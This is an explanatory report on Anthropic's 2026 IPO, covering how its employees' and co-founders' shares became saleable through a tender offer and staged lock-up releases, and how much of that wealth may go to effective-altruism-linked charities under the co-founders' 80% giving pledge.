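# Anthropic employees' wealth and the nonprofits it may fund

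## Anthropic, its rising valuation and effective altruism

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that makes the Claude family of AI models. It went public in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, roughly eight times its valuation fourteen months earlier. The rise made many of its employees rich, because Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and several colleagues have pledged part of their income. A very large sum may therefore reach nonprofits in the coming years. Many of the likely recipients have links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to find the ways of giving and working that do the most good.

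### The company and its shares

The seven founded Anthropic in January 2021 after leaving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, 2026). They are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei (chief executive and president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Press reports often count Benjamin Mann, who has been there from the start, as an eighth co-founder, but Anthropic does not include him among the "co-founders" in its stock-market filing.

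Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a kind of for-profit company under Delaware law. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for its listing, Anthropic explains that it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct materially affects and against its stated purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint a majority of the board, and its trustees should have no financial stake in the outcome.

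Anthropic is a company with shareholders who hope for a return, not a charity, and its legal form does not require the company or its employees to donate. The legal form could affect donations only through the share price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would discount the stock because the company must weigh other interests against theirs.

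Young technology companies commonly pay employees partly in shares, which saves cash and gives staff a reason to stay. The shares *vest*, meaning that employees earn them in instalments by remaining at the company. On a four-year schedule, which is common in American start-ups, someone who leaves after two years keeps about half of their shares.

Grants come in two main forms. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share, which the employee receives once it vests. An option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed in advance, so it is worth only the difference between that price and the current one. Anthropic uses both. Lichtenberg's count of each co-founder's holding, about 240 million shares, includes some 2.2 million options and 640,000 restricted stock units. (Anthropic also planned a special Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders. It carries votes on a few matters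 and no claim on any money, so it has no bearing on donations.)

### From $183 billion to $1.5 trillion

A private company has no daily share price. It gets a valuation when it sells new shares to investors. The price they pay per share, multiplied by the number of shares in existence, gives an estimate of what the whole company is worth. Anthropic raised $30 billion on 12 February 2026, the date on the announcement by GIC (2026), the Singaporean fund that led the round with the investment firm Coatue. Anthropic gave its *post-money* valuation, which includes the $30 billion, as $380 billion. Its *pre-money* valuation, which excludes the new money, was therefore $350 billion. Both figures appear in coverage from that month. *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (Gülen, 2026) reported the lower one when Anthropic let staff sell some of their shares a little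 later.

Investors in February put in money equal to about 8% of the company's $380 billion post-money valuation. That valuation applies the share price they agreed to all other shares, including those of employees who had no part in the negotiation.

Anthropic's valuation rose steeply both before and after that round. It was $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic raises $13 billion at $183 billion valuation* (2025). On 2 September 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a $13 billion round at a post-money valuation of $183 billion. The valuation reached $380 billion in February 2026, and on 28 May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at $965 billion. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, the figure in Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5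 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

Sales growth explains much of the rise in valuation. Run-rate revenue, which projects a full year's sales from a shorter period, was $4 billion in July 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic reported $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $47 billion in May. Investors thus valued Anthropic at about 27 times run-rate revenue in February and about 21 times in May. The valuation grew more slowly than revenue between those two rounds, which suggests that enthusiasm alone did not drive the increase. But run-rate revenue is a projection, and Anthropic's costs are also enormous. Roytburg (2026), in *What's rarer than a unicorn?*, noted that Anthropic had pushed back its target for positive cash flow to 2028.

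Suppose an employee owned 0.01% of Anthropic in September 2025, fully vested, and has neither sold shares nor received new grants since. The safer way to estimate the gain is to track the value of the employee's shares, because each time Anthropic issues new shares, every existing holder's percentage of the company shrinks, an effect called *dilution*. Taking 0.01% of each valuation, which gives $18.3 million at the start and $150 million at the IPO, ignores dilution and so overstates the gain.

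The share prices come from *Anthropic stock*, a data page run by Forge, a marketplace for private-company shares. Its May price matches the one Lichtenberg took from the company's filing. Anthropic split each common share into ten in September 2026, so the table shows earlier prices divided by ten. The employee owns about 1.3 million post-split shares throughout.

| Date | Event | Valuation | Price per share | Value of the holding | Share of the company |
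|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion round | $183 billion | $14.10 | $18.3 million | 0.0100% |
| February 2026 | $30 billion round | $380 billion | $25.91 | $33.6 million | 0.0089% |
| May 2026 | $65 billion round | $965 billion | $58.90 | $76.5 million | 0.0079% |
| November 2026 | IPO | about $1.5 trillion | $83.00 | $108 million | 0.0072% |

The valuation went up about 8.2 times and the holding about 5.9 times. The gap is dilution. Dividing valuation by price implies roughly 13 billion shares in September 2025 and 18 billion at the IPO, where Anthropic (2026) sold 1.1 billion new shares to the public and another 313 million to a group of technology companies. (The percentages are approximate, since valuations do not all count options and convertible debt in the same way.)

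Most early estimates of how much Anthropic's staff might give started from the $380 billion valuation. The company's value has roughly quadrupled since then, but a share held since February 2026 has a little more than tripled in price. Multiplying an old estimate of somebody's wealth by four therefore overstates their current wealth by about a quarter. The error is probably smaller for employees as a group, because they received some of the shares issued since then.

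Until the listing, the employee in the example could not have spent most of this money. The shares had no open market, and employees generally had to wait for the company to arrange a sale. The price was also set by investors in the funding rounds, who bought preferred stock, which carries rights that ordinary shares lack. According to Forge's data, these rights include getting their investment back first if the company is sold or wound up. Lichtenberg therefore calls a private-round price "only a rough guide" to what a founder's shares are worth.

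Employees may owe tax on shares they cannot yet sell. Roytburg gives the example of Stripe, a payments company that raised $6.5 billion in 2023 to let employees cash out and pay their tax bills. Stripe said it did not need the funds itself.

A listing makes shares much easier to sell, though not everyone can sell immediately. It also replaces a price negotiated occasionally with one that changes every minute. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on the first day, valuing the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, or about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By the end of that week, its value had fallen to $1.6 trillion, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (2026).

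The following week the shares fell as low as $73.85, below the offer price, and on 30 November they closed at $106.45. Both figures come from the news aggregator AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The shares closed at $91.88 on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). For the employee with 1.3 million shares, that is $96 million at the low, $138 million about a week later and $119 million on 4 December, and any dollar estimate of future donations will vary with the share price too.

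### Effective altruism

Effective altruists, or EAs, try to direct money and work to the areas where an extra dollar or year would achieve the most, whereas most people give to causes they have some connection with. EAs commonly judge a cause by its importance (how much is at stake), its tractability (how far effort can change things) and its neglectedness (how little others are already doing). *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, describes EA as a social and ideological movement that prizes empiricism and impartiality and at times leans towards technocracy.

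This way of thinking has led effective altruists to three quite different main causes. In global health, the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends groups that provide malaria medicines, bed nets, supplements and vaccines, mostly for children in poor countries. The second cause is animal welfare, because factory farms hold vast numbers of animals and little charitable money is spent on them. The third is reducing risks from AI, above all the risk that people build systems they cannot control. Transformer argues that the field of AI safety would probably not exist in its present form if effective altruists had not judged it important, tractable and neglected.

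The causes compete for the same money, and effective altruists disagree about which to fund. A donor who wants strong evidence that a gift works tends to favor bed nets, while one willing to bet on a small chance of averting a catastrophe may give everything to AI safety. Knowing that a donor is an effective altruist therefore gives only a rough idea of where the money will go.

### Anthropic's ties to the movement

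The closest tie is Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. He co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, the large grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to Transformer, he led the work on the February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its models. In a post from about that time, he wrote that many Anthropic employees were "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations to it.

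Giving What We Can, which the philosopher and effective altruism co-originator Will MacAskill co-founded, asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, who was once married to MacAskill, have signed publicly. Transformer calls it almost certain that "dozens, if not hundreds" of their colleagues have signed too, but that is a guess, and the article gives no count. The pledge is not legally binding. It also covers income, and shares that rise in price without being sold are not income in the ordinary sense, so a signature reveals little about what will happen to a large shareholding.

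Mann published a blog post in 2019 titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". In early 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Registrations are a weak measure of how many people at Anthropic hold EA views, since three of the registrants were recruiters, who presumably came to hire, and many sympathetic employees would have stayed at home.

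Some of Anthropic's early money came from effective altruism circles. According to Forge, its investors include Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who is Coefficient Giving's biggest funder, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and long-standing donor to AI safety work. Forge also lists FTX Ventures, an arm of the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most notorious donor.

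Nearly all of the evidence about staff comes from the one Transformer article, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder. The individual facts are mostly public and easy to check. Transformer uses them to predict that EA will "inevitably have an outsized influence" on where employees' money goes. That prediction seems reasonable for the senior people the article names, but there is much less evidence about the rest of the workforce.

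Transformer reports that the Amodeis have distanced themselves from effective altruism, though it quotes neither of them on the subject. It is hard to tell how far they have moved away from it. Dario Amodei has signed the Giving What We Can pledge, which is about as close to formal membership as the movement has. Daniela Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky is a real connection, but a spouse's career is poor evidence of a person's own views on charity. The co-founders' formal promise does not settle the matter either, because Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, found that the company's filing leaves both the recipients and the timing of the gifts open.

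## How employees turn shares into cash

An Anthropic employee who wants to donate cash first needs a buyer for their shares. In February 2026 Anthropic set up a *tender offer*, in which shareholders of a private company may sell a limited number of shares at a set price. In November it held its *IPO* (initial public offering, the first sale of a company's shares on a stock market), which allowed the shares to trade on the open market. Most employees still cannot sell most of their shares, because a *lock-up* restricts sales by insiders for months after the listing.

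In February, investors wanted to buy more shares than employees would sell, and existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of stock in the IPO. Most of the employees' wealth is therefore still in shares.

### The February tender offer

Anthropic planned the sale while it was negotiating its $30 billion funding round. In early February, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that the company was arranging to let some employees sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion. The offer went ahead later that month. TechBriefly (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that current and former employees could sell a total of $5–6 billion in shares, depending on how many took part. Mowke (2026), in *Anthropic allows employees to sell shares at $350 billion valuation*, added that only some of them qualified and that outside investors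 would buy the shares.

The investors' money went to the sellers rather than to Anthropic. The company issued no new shares, so the sale did not dilute existing shareholders. Employees who sold had cash, less any tax they owed, to spend, invest or give away months before the listing.

How much each person could sell is less clear. Companies often require a minimum length of service and cap each person's sales at a percentage of their holding or a dollar amount. Mowke mentions no cap, but could easily have left one out of a short news summary.

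Accounts also differ on the valuation used to price the tender. Some give the funding round's pre-money valuation of $350 billion, and others give its post-money valuation of $380 billion. The correct figure is $350 billion, which Bloomberg Law described as a pre-money valuation and the one under discussion in the funding round.

Both valuations imply the same price per share, so employees could sell at roughly what the new investors paid, about $259, or $25.91 after the September split. That seems a rather good price, because buyers often want a discount on ordinary shares, which lack the extra rights of investors' preferred stock. Treating the $350 billion valuation as a post-money figure would wrongly suggest that employees accepted about 8% less than the investors paid.

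Even so, many employees kept their shares. Bloomberg later reported, in a headline carried by Ben's Bites' *Sources*, that the completed sale fell short of the $6 billion investors wanted because employees were holding on to their shares ahead of the IPO. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the sale, and the headline doesn't include a total. The often-quoted $6 billion is therefore the most that investors were ready to spend. Employees received a smaller amount, which could have been $5.5 billion or much less.

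The explanation is plausible because Anthropic's run-rate revenue had more than tripled in the seven months before the sale, and employees could see the business growing from the inside. Some may have had other reasons to wait. Selling can bring a large tax bill, and Anthropic matches gifts of shares, so employees who meant to donate their shares had a reason not to sell them first.

Stock that employees sold for $1 million in February would have been worth $3.2 million at the IPO. If investors had bought the full $6 billion, employees would have sold shares worth about $19 billion at the IPO price. The low take-up probably meant that charities received less money in 2026 but could receive more in 2027, if the share price holds and the employees who waited do give.

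### The IPO in November

In August, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was working on a plan to let existing shareholders sell some stock in the offering, and was considering longer lock-ups than usual. Anthropic kept both ideas, but with only a very small sale by existing shareholders.

In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, Anthropic proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. Existing holders would sell another 23,648,646. Demand was strong enough for Anthropic (2026) to set the price at $83 eight days later and raise its own part of the sale to 956 million shares. The underwriters, the banks that ran the offering, then used their option to buy 147 million more. All of the extra shares came from Anthropic, and the number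 sold by existing holders did not change.

Those holders received about $1.96 billion before fees at $83 a share, or 2% of the $93.5 billion offering. Anthropic describes them only as "certain selling stockholders" in its closing announcement. They may include investors as well as employees, so employees received at most about $2 billion from the offering itself.

Press reports give several totals for the IPO. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) put it at $81.3 billion without the underwriters' option, while Anthropic's own figure of $93.5 billion includes the option. Seven technology companies, among them Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also bought $26 billion of non-voting stock in a private sale at the same price, bringing the total to $119.5 billion. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). That money belongs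 to the company, so employees cannot give any of it away.

### The share price since the listing

The share price has been very unstable. It opened at $111.50 and fell back close to $83 by the second day. The table gives closing prices for the first two and a half weeks.

| Date | Closing price | Compared with the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | +17% |
| 20 November | $88.91 | +7% |
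| 23 November | $87.64 | +6% |
| 25 November | $82.79 | −0.3% |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +28% |
| 2 December | $111.78 | +35% |
| 4 December | $91.88 | +11% |

The wider market does not explain all of this. Canelakes points out that the shares fell on 23 November, when the Nasdaq rose by about 6%. 채 (2026) reports in *앤트로픽, 공모가 밑돌았는데 솔라나 토큰화 주식 보유자는 6일 만에 약 12만 명* that the shares dropped by as much as 14% during the next day's trading, to $75.85. They then gained 35% between the closes on 25 November and 2 December, and lost 18% over the following two days.

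One cause is probably the small number of shares on the market. Lee (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개*, calculates that the shares sold in the IPO are about 8.6% of those outstanding, and argues that so small a supply makes the price swing widely. Because trading in this small fraction sets the price for all the shares, the price is also a poor guide to what employees could get if many of them sold at once.

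Even at the offer price, some websites put Anthropic's value closer to $1.1 trillion than $1.5 trillion because they count only the shares that already exist, about 13.4 billion. The $1.5 trillion figure is *fully diluted*, meaning it also includes shares that Anthropic would issue if, for example, employees exercised their options and their restricted stock units vested. Much of the difference is therefore stock that employees may later own.

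### When insiders can sell

Underwriters usually require a lock-up to keep insiders from selling large numbers of shares in the first weeks of trading. Anthropic's lock-up covers the co-founders, directors and officers, current and former employees, consultants and earlier investors. People who bought shares in the IPO can sell them at any time.

Insiders could sell a first, small part of their holdings right away. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the final prospectus allowed current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the co-founders to sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day after the prospectus date, which was 19 November. At $83 each, those shares were worth $26 billion, more than four times the most that investors would have spent in February. That day gave staff a far bigger opportunity to raise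 cash than either the tender offer or the IPO itself.

Nobody outside the company knows how many of them used it. Investors traded 857 million shares that day, but trading volume does not show who sold.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that the 10 November version of the filing capped the first-day release at 10% of everything the group had under lock-up. If the final version kept that cap and the 315 million shares are the full 10%, the group has about 3.15 billion shares and rights to shares, worth some $261 billion at the offer price. Compton's *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (2026) gives a figure of $232 billion for Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees. The two figures are reasonably close, given that the larger one also includes directors, consultants and people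 who have left.

The rest of the schedule runs for a year. The table combines MarketWatch's account of the prospectus with the final deadlines in Canelakes' article, and values each release at the offer price.

| Date | What may become saleable | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million shares of staff, consultants and non-founder directors and officers | $26 billion |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million shares | $25 billion |
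| 5 January 2027 | 303 million shares | $25 billion |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million shares | $29 billion |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million shares | $29 billion |
| Second full trading day after the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion shares | $141 billion |
| 17 May 2027 at the latest | Everything else, for most holders | |
| 18 November 2027 at the latest | Everything else, for the co-founders | |

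The last two dates fall 180 and 365 days after the prospectus. The 180-day limit could end sooner, after Anthropic publishes its results for the first quarter of 2027, and the co-founders' 365-day limit could end after the third-quarter results. American companies tend to publish first-quarter results between mid-April and mid-May and third-quarter results in late October or early November, so an early release would probably bring either date forward by only a few weeks. The co-founders can also sell part of their holdings around the 180-day mark.

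(Lee found two secondary sources that disagree about the date of the last winter release. EconoTimes places it 76 days after the prospectus, which comes to 2 February and matches MarketWatch.)

Employees will get only part of the winter releases, and it is not clear how much, because the releases also include Class N shares, non-voting shares held mainly by Anthropic's business partners. Lock-up agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that options, restricted stock units and convertible notes would create. The four winter releases come to 8% of that total, and the release after the annual results adds another 11%. If an employee sold the full 10% in November and received a proportional part of each later release, they could have sold roughly 30% of their holding by the time the annual results are out.

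The other 70% would have to wait for later releases. This fits the Associated Press story *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), which reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

### Gifts of shares during the lock-up

Pollard's report implies that an employee cannot avoid the lock-up by donating shares instead of selling them. At many companies, an insider may give away locked shares if the recipient agrees to keep them until the lock-up ends. Anthropic's terms seem stricter, at least for most of what its employees own. But Pollard writes of "many" employees and "the bulk" of their shares, so there may be exceptions, and employees could presumably have donated the shares they were free to sell on the first day.

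The stricter rule may not delay charities' sales by much, because a charity that accepted locked shares in December could not have sold them before the spring anyway. The rule matters more to the donor, who cannot complete the gift in 2026 and so may have to wait another year for the tax deduction.

Charities and donor-advised funds that received Anthropic shares before the listing may also be restricted from selling them. MarketWatch notes that the 15.5 billion figure includes shares under *market standoff* agreements. These agreements are part of the terms on which people first receive a private company's stock, and they forbid sales for a set period after an IPO. They usually also bind anyone who later receives the stock as a gift. The $1.5 trillion valuation implies about 18 billion fully diluted shares, and the public bought 1.1 billion of those in the IPO. The 15.5 billion shares are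 therefore roughly nine-tenths of the remainder, so most donated shares are probably restricted too.

Insiders can still give away cash they already have. Pollard reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at least one co-founder will donate within weeks to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. The co-founders were not part of the first-day release, so the money may well come from earlier share sales or other savings.

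### Whether the price will hold

The releases could push the price down. Michael Kramer, the fund manager who wrote the MarketWatch article, calculates that the number of shares free to trade will rise from 1.1 billion to about 2.75 billion by early February, before the much larger release that follows the annual results. He expects the price to drift lower if holders sell. Jack Selby, who runs the venture firm Copper Sky, warned in an interview that EconoTimes covered that the end of insider lock-ups could contribute to a fall across the whole market.

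But the schedule is public, so investors who expect heavy selling in December can already pay less in November. Employees may also keep their shares once they are free to sell them. Those who turned down $25.91 in February were willing to wait, though if they were waiting for the IPO, they now have less reason to hold. The rise to $111.78 on 2 December doesn't show how the large releases affect the price, because it came before the first of them.

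The AI chip maker Cerebras listed about six months before Anthropic, and its shares had fallen sharply by early November. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* describes this as bad news for employees who had held on to their shares. One company's experience is weak evidence about another's, especially when the other is much larger. But it does show that employees who keep their shares through a lock-up are taking a real risk, as is any charity counting on those shares.

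### A worked example

A hypothetical engineer at Anthropic has $10 million of fully vested shares at the February 2026 tender price, or about 386,000 shares after adjusting for the September split. The table shows what the engineer would have had at the IPO after selling different amounts in February. It leaves out tax, any cap on sales and any shares that vested later. The values are based on the share price, so they already account for dilution.

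| Sold in February | Shares kept | Value of those shares at $83 | Cash and shares together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 386,000 | $32.0 million | $32.0 million |
| $2 million | 309,000 | $25.6 million | $27.6 million |
| $5 million | 193,000 | $16.0 million | $21.0 million |
| $10 million | none | none | $10.0 million |

An engineer who sold $2 million of shares in February could have given away all the after-tax proceeds that spring. If the 10% limit applied equally to each person, the engineer could then have sold about 31,000 of the remaining shares on 19 November, for $3 million at that day's closing price. The other 278,000 shares were worth $23 million on 25 November, $31.1 million on 2 December and $25.5 million on 4 December, but the engineer could not sell any of them on those dates.

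The engineer could sell about 60,000 more shares in early 2027, with a proportional part of the winter releases and of the one after the annual results. The remaining 218,000 would become saleable by 17 May. If the engineer has promised those shares to a charity, the gift is worth $18.1 million at the offer price and $24.4 million at the closing price on 2 December. It would be worth $5.6 million if the shares fell back to the price investors paid in February.

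## The co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has promised to give away 80% of a stake that was worth about $20 billion at the IPO price. The promises total about $112 billion, but they are not legally binding and have no deadline, and the co-founders have not said who will get the money. Earlier technology founders have mostly been slow to give, so the co-founders seem more likely to delay for a long time than to refuse to give.

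### "Wealth" and "equity"

The pledge seems to have first come up in December 2024, in a passing remark in a long video. It became widely known in January 2026, when Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of AI. He wrote, "All of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of our wealth". As Sataua explains, Amodei was arguing that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects. He feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

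Anthropic worded the pledge differently in its October prospectus, writing that each of the seven co-founders had "pledged to dedicate 80% of their personal equity in Anthropic" to philanthropy.

The difference is probably small for now, because nearly all of each co-founder's fortune is presumably Anthropic stock, but it will grow as they sell shares. A co-founder who sells $1 billion of shares and buys property with the money still has that wealth, but no longer as equity. Under the January wording, $800 million of it should go to charity (ignoring tax). Under the October wording, the amount depends on whether the 80% applies to the shares they held when they made the pledge, at the IPO or on some later date.

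The co-founders have already sold some shares. According to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, which cites the final prospectus, they sold all 23.65 million of the existing shares sold in the IPO. Divided equally, that is 3,378,378 shares each, which would have fetched almost exactly $250 million at $74, the midpoint of Anthropic's first proposed price range. Each co-founder probably aimed to raise that amount. At the final price of $83, they would have received about $280 million each, before fees and tax.

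"Personal" is also a little vague. The prospectus counts shares in trusts towards each co-founder's holding, and it counts about 264,500 options and restricted stock units belonging to Daniela Amodei's husband towards hers. She might reasonably exclude his from her pledge.

The co-founders could "dedicate" their shares without giving them directly to a working charity. Sataua notes that they could use private foundations or *donor-advised funds*, accounts at a charity from which the donor later recommends grants. A co-founder who moved 80% of their shares into such an account would have kept the promise, even if no clinic or research group received anything for years.

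The co-founders have not necessarily changed their minds. Anthropic's lawyers would have had good reason to prefer the narrower word, because investors can sue a company over misleading statements in a prospectus. Anthropic can count its co-founders' shares but not the rest of their wealth.

### What the pledge leaves open

In the prospectus, Anthropic describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, so a co-founder can reduce or cancel theirs without breaching a contract. American courts have sometimes enforced a promise to a particular charity, especially when the charity spent money because it relied on the promise. The co-founders have not publicly promised anything to a particular charity, so it is hard to see who could sue.

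The closest comparison to the co-founders' pledge is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010. Its signatories promise to give away at least half of their wealth, during their lives or in their wills, and the promise is not legally binding. Anthropic's co-founders have promised a larger share, 80%, but have not set a date for giving it away.

Because the pledge has no deadline, a co-founder whose shares are rising could give away large sums every year and still be far from 80%, without breaking the pledge. Suppose a co-founder has $20 billion of stock that gains 10% a year, and gives $1 billion of it to charity at the end of each year. After ten years, the co-founder has given away $10 billion, which would make them one of the largest donors in the world. They have parted with about 31% of their original shares, and the rest are worth about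 $36 billion.

Giving away 80% of the shares within ten years would require much more. At a constant price of $83, each co-founder would have to donate about $1.6 billion a year, and the seven together about $11 billion. According to Pollard, Coefficient Giving has directed just over $8 billion in total since 2014.

The co-founders do not appear to have a plan to report on their progress. Outsiders will still see part of the giving, because US securities law requires directors and senior executives of listed companies to disclose gifts of shares within two business days. That rule should cover at least Dario and Daniela Amodei. But the disclosures usually don't name the recipient, and a donor-advised fund doesn't have to publicly name the donor behind a grant.

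Founders often delay giving away shares because shares carry votes, and giving them away can mean losing control of the company. Anthropic's co-founders don't have this reason to delay, because a company owned by the seven of them has a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Sataua reports that a co-founder keeps a say over the special share as long as they retain 2% of the ordinary voting shares they held at the IPO, so they could give away the other 98% without losing that say.

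### What 80% is worth

The table uses the share counts for 30 September 2026 that Lichtenberg found in the prospectus and values the shares at the IPO price.

| Co-founder | Shares | Value at $83 | 80% of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Brown | 244.2 million | $20.3 billion | $16.2 billion |
| Chris Olah | 242.9 million | $20.2 billion | $16.1 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | 242.4 million | $20.1 billion | $16.1 billion |
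| Jack Clark | 242.3 million | $20.1 billion | $16.1 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | 241.4 million | $20.0 billion | $16.0 billion |
| Dario Amodei | 240.6 million | $20.0 billion | $16.0 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | 231.8 million | $19.2 billion | $15.4 billion |
| Together | 1.69 billion | $139.9 billion | $111.9 billion |

The total matches the $112 billion in Pollard's report. It includes the shares that the co-founders later sold in the IPO. Without those shares, the pledge covers about $110 billion of stock.

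(The pledge in the prospectus does not include Benjamin Mann, the eighth co-founder in some press reports.)

Each $1 rise in the share price adds about $1.3 billion to the pledge. The pledged stock was worth $98 billion at its low in late November, $149 billion at the close on 2 December and $122 billion two days later. These price changes also explain why estimates of individual fortunes differ. *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026) puts Clark's wealth at $23.3 billion rather than $20.1 billion, which is about what his shares were worth at the end of the first day's trading.

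Estimates from early 2026 are much lower. Transformer used Forbes's figure of roughly 1.8% of the company for each co-founder, together with the $380 billion valuation from February. The calculation is:

- 1.8% of $380 billion is $6.84 billion.
- 80% of that is about $5.5 billion for each co-founder.
- Seven times that is about $38 billion.

(Transformer's own figures, $5.4 billion and $37.8 billion, are slightly lower because of rounding.)

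The IPO figures imply a smaller percentage. If $112 billion is 80% of seven stakes, each stake is worth $20 billion, or 1.3% of $1.5 trillion. The difference does not necessarily mean that the co-founders sold more than a quarter of their shares in between.

Dilution explains much of the difference. February's valuation and share price imply that Anthropic had about 14.7 billion shares, counting those it had yet to issue. A stake of 240 million shares was 1.6% of that, but only 1.3% by the IPO, when the count had grown to 18.1 billion. Forbes's estimate was therefore probably a bit high to begin with, as Anthropic had not yet published the co-founders' holdings. If they held about as many shares in February as in September, their pledge was worth around $35 billion in February and has since risen in line with the share price.

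The 1.8% figure is also correct today if only shares that actually exist are counted. Bercea puts that number at 13.2 billion, and 240 million is 1.8% of it. But applying that percentage to the fully diluted valuation of $1.5 trillion would put the pledge at $151 billion, about a third too high.

Focal News' *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (2026) compares the pledge with Forbes's totals for America's biggest donors, including Buffett ($68.3 billion) and Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates ($52.6 billion). The comparison gives a sense of scale but favors the co-founders, because Forbes counted money that Buffett and the Gateses had already given.

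### Gifts so far

The clearest evidence of large-scale giving is from Dario Amodei. Lichtenberg found that 4.6 million of the 245 million shares listed under his name in the prospectus are in donor-advised funds. He no longer owns those shares, but he still votes them under proxy agreements. They were worth $382 million at the IPO price and about $423 million on 4 December, though probably much less when he gave them.

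That gift is very large by ordinary standards, but it is only about 2% of the shares he would otherwise have. At least 97% of his pledge is therefore still unfulfilled.

The other six co-founders may also have given shares away. Amodei's gift appears in the ownership table only because he kept the right to vote the shares. If a co-founder gave shares away outright, the table would show only a smaller holding. McCandlish has about 10 million fewer shares than the others, which could reflect a gift, but he may have sold shares or received fewer to begin with.

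Another gift may follow soon. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 20 November that an Anthropic founder will make a large donation to Trump Accounts, according to Reuters' *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says* (2026). The article doesn't give the founder's name or the amount. The cash could have come from the IPO sale.

If the gift goes ahead, it would be unusual for effective altruism, which tends to send money to countries much poorer than the United States. That's a reason to be careful about predicting the recipients from the co-founders' old friendships.

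Some of the co-founders took an interest in charity long before they had much money. Pollard describes Kaplan and Dario Amodei, as doctoral students, sharing a car to a fellowship event and discussing on the way how to find the most effective charities. In 2010, while still a student, Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog about his donations the previous year, which included $10,000 in a single gift. The gift was probably well over a tenth of his income, and he had no public reputation to protect at the time.

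### Whether they will follow through

Other technology founders have a mixed record of giving. According to a short history in Transformer, Bill Hewlett and Bill Gates set up huge foundations, while Steve Jobs reportedly never took part in public philanthropy. Most of those who did give started long after their companies had gone public, often after they had retired.

Facebook's co-founders began giving earlier. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna launched their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011, the year before Facebook's IPO. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan announced the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative in 2015, although Transformer dates it to around the IPO. David Callahan, who founded the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the two couples had "signaled a shift in norms around tech wealth". Under the new norm, founders could give while still running their companies.

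These few famous cases don't show what proportion of such promises people keep. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects people who made their money in AI to move faster, because they believe the technology brings both great danger and great promise.

A co-founder who expects Anthropic's shares to keep rising may sincerely believe for decades that waiting to give will leave charities with more money. One who expects AI to transform the world within a few years has much less reason to wait. The co-founders probably hold both beliefs to some degree, so it is hard to guess from what they say about AI when they will give.

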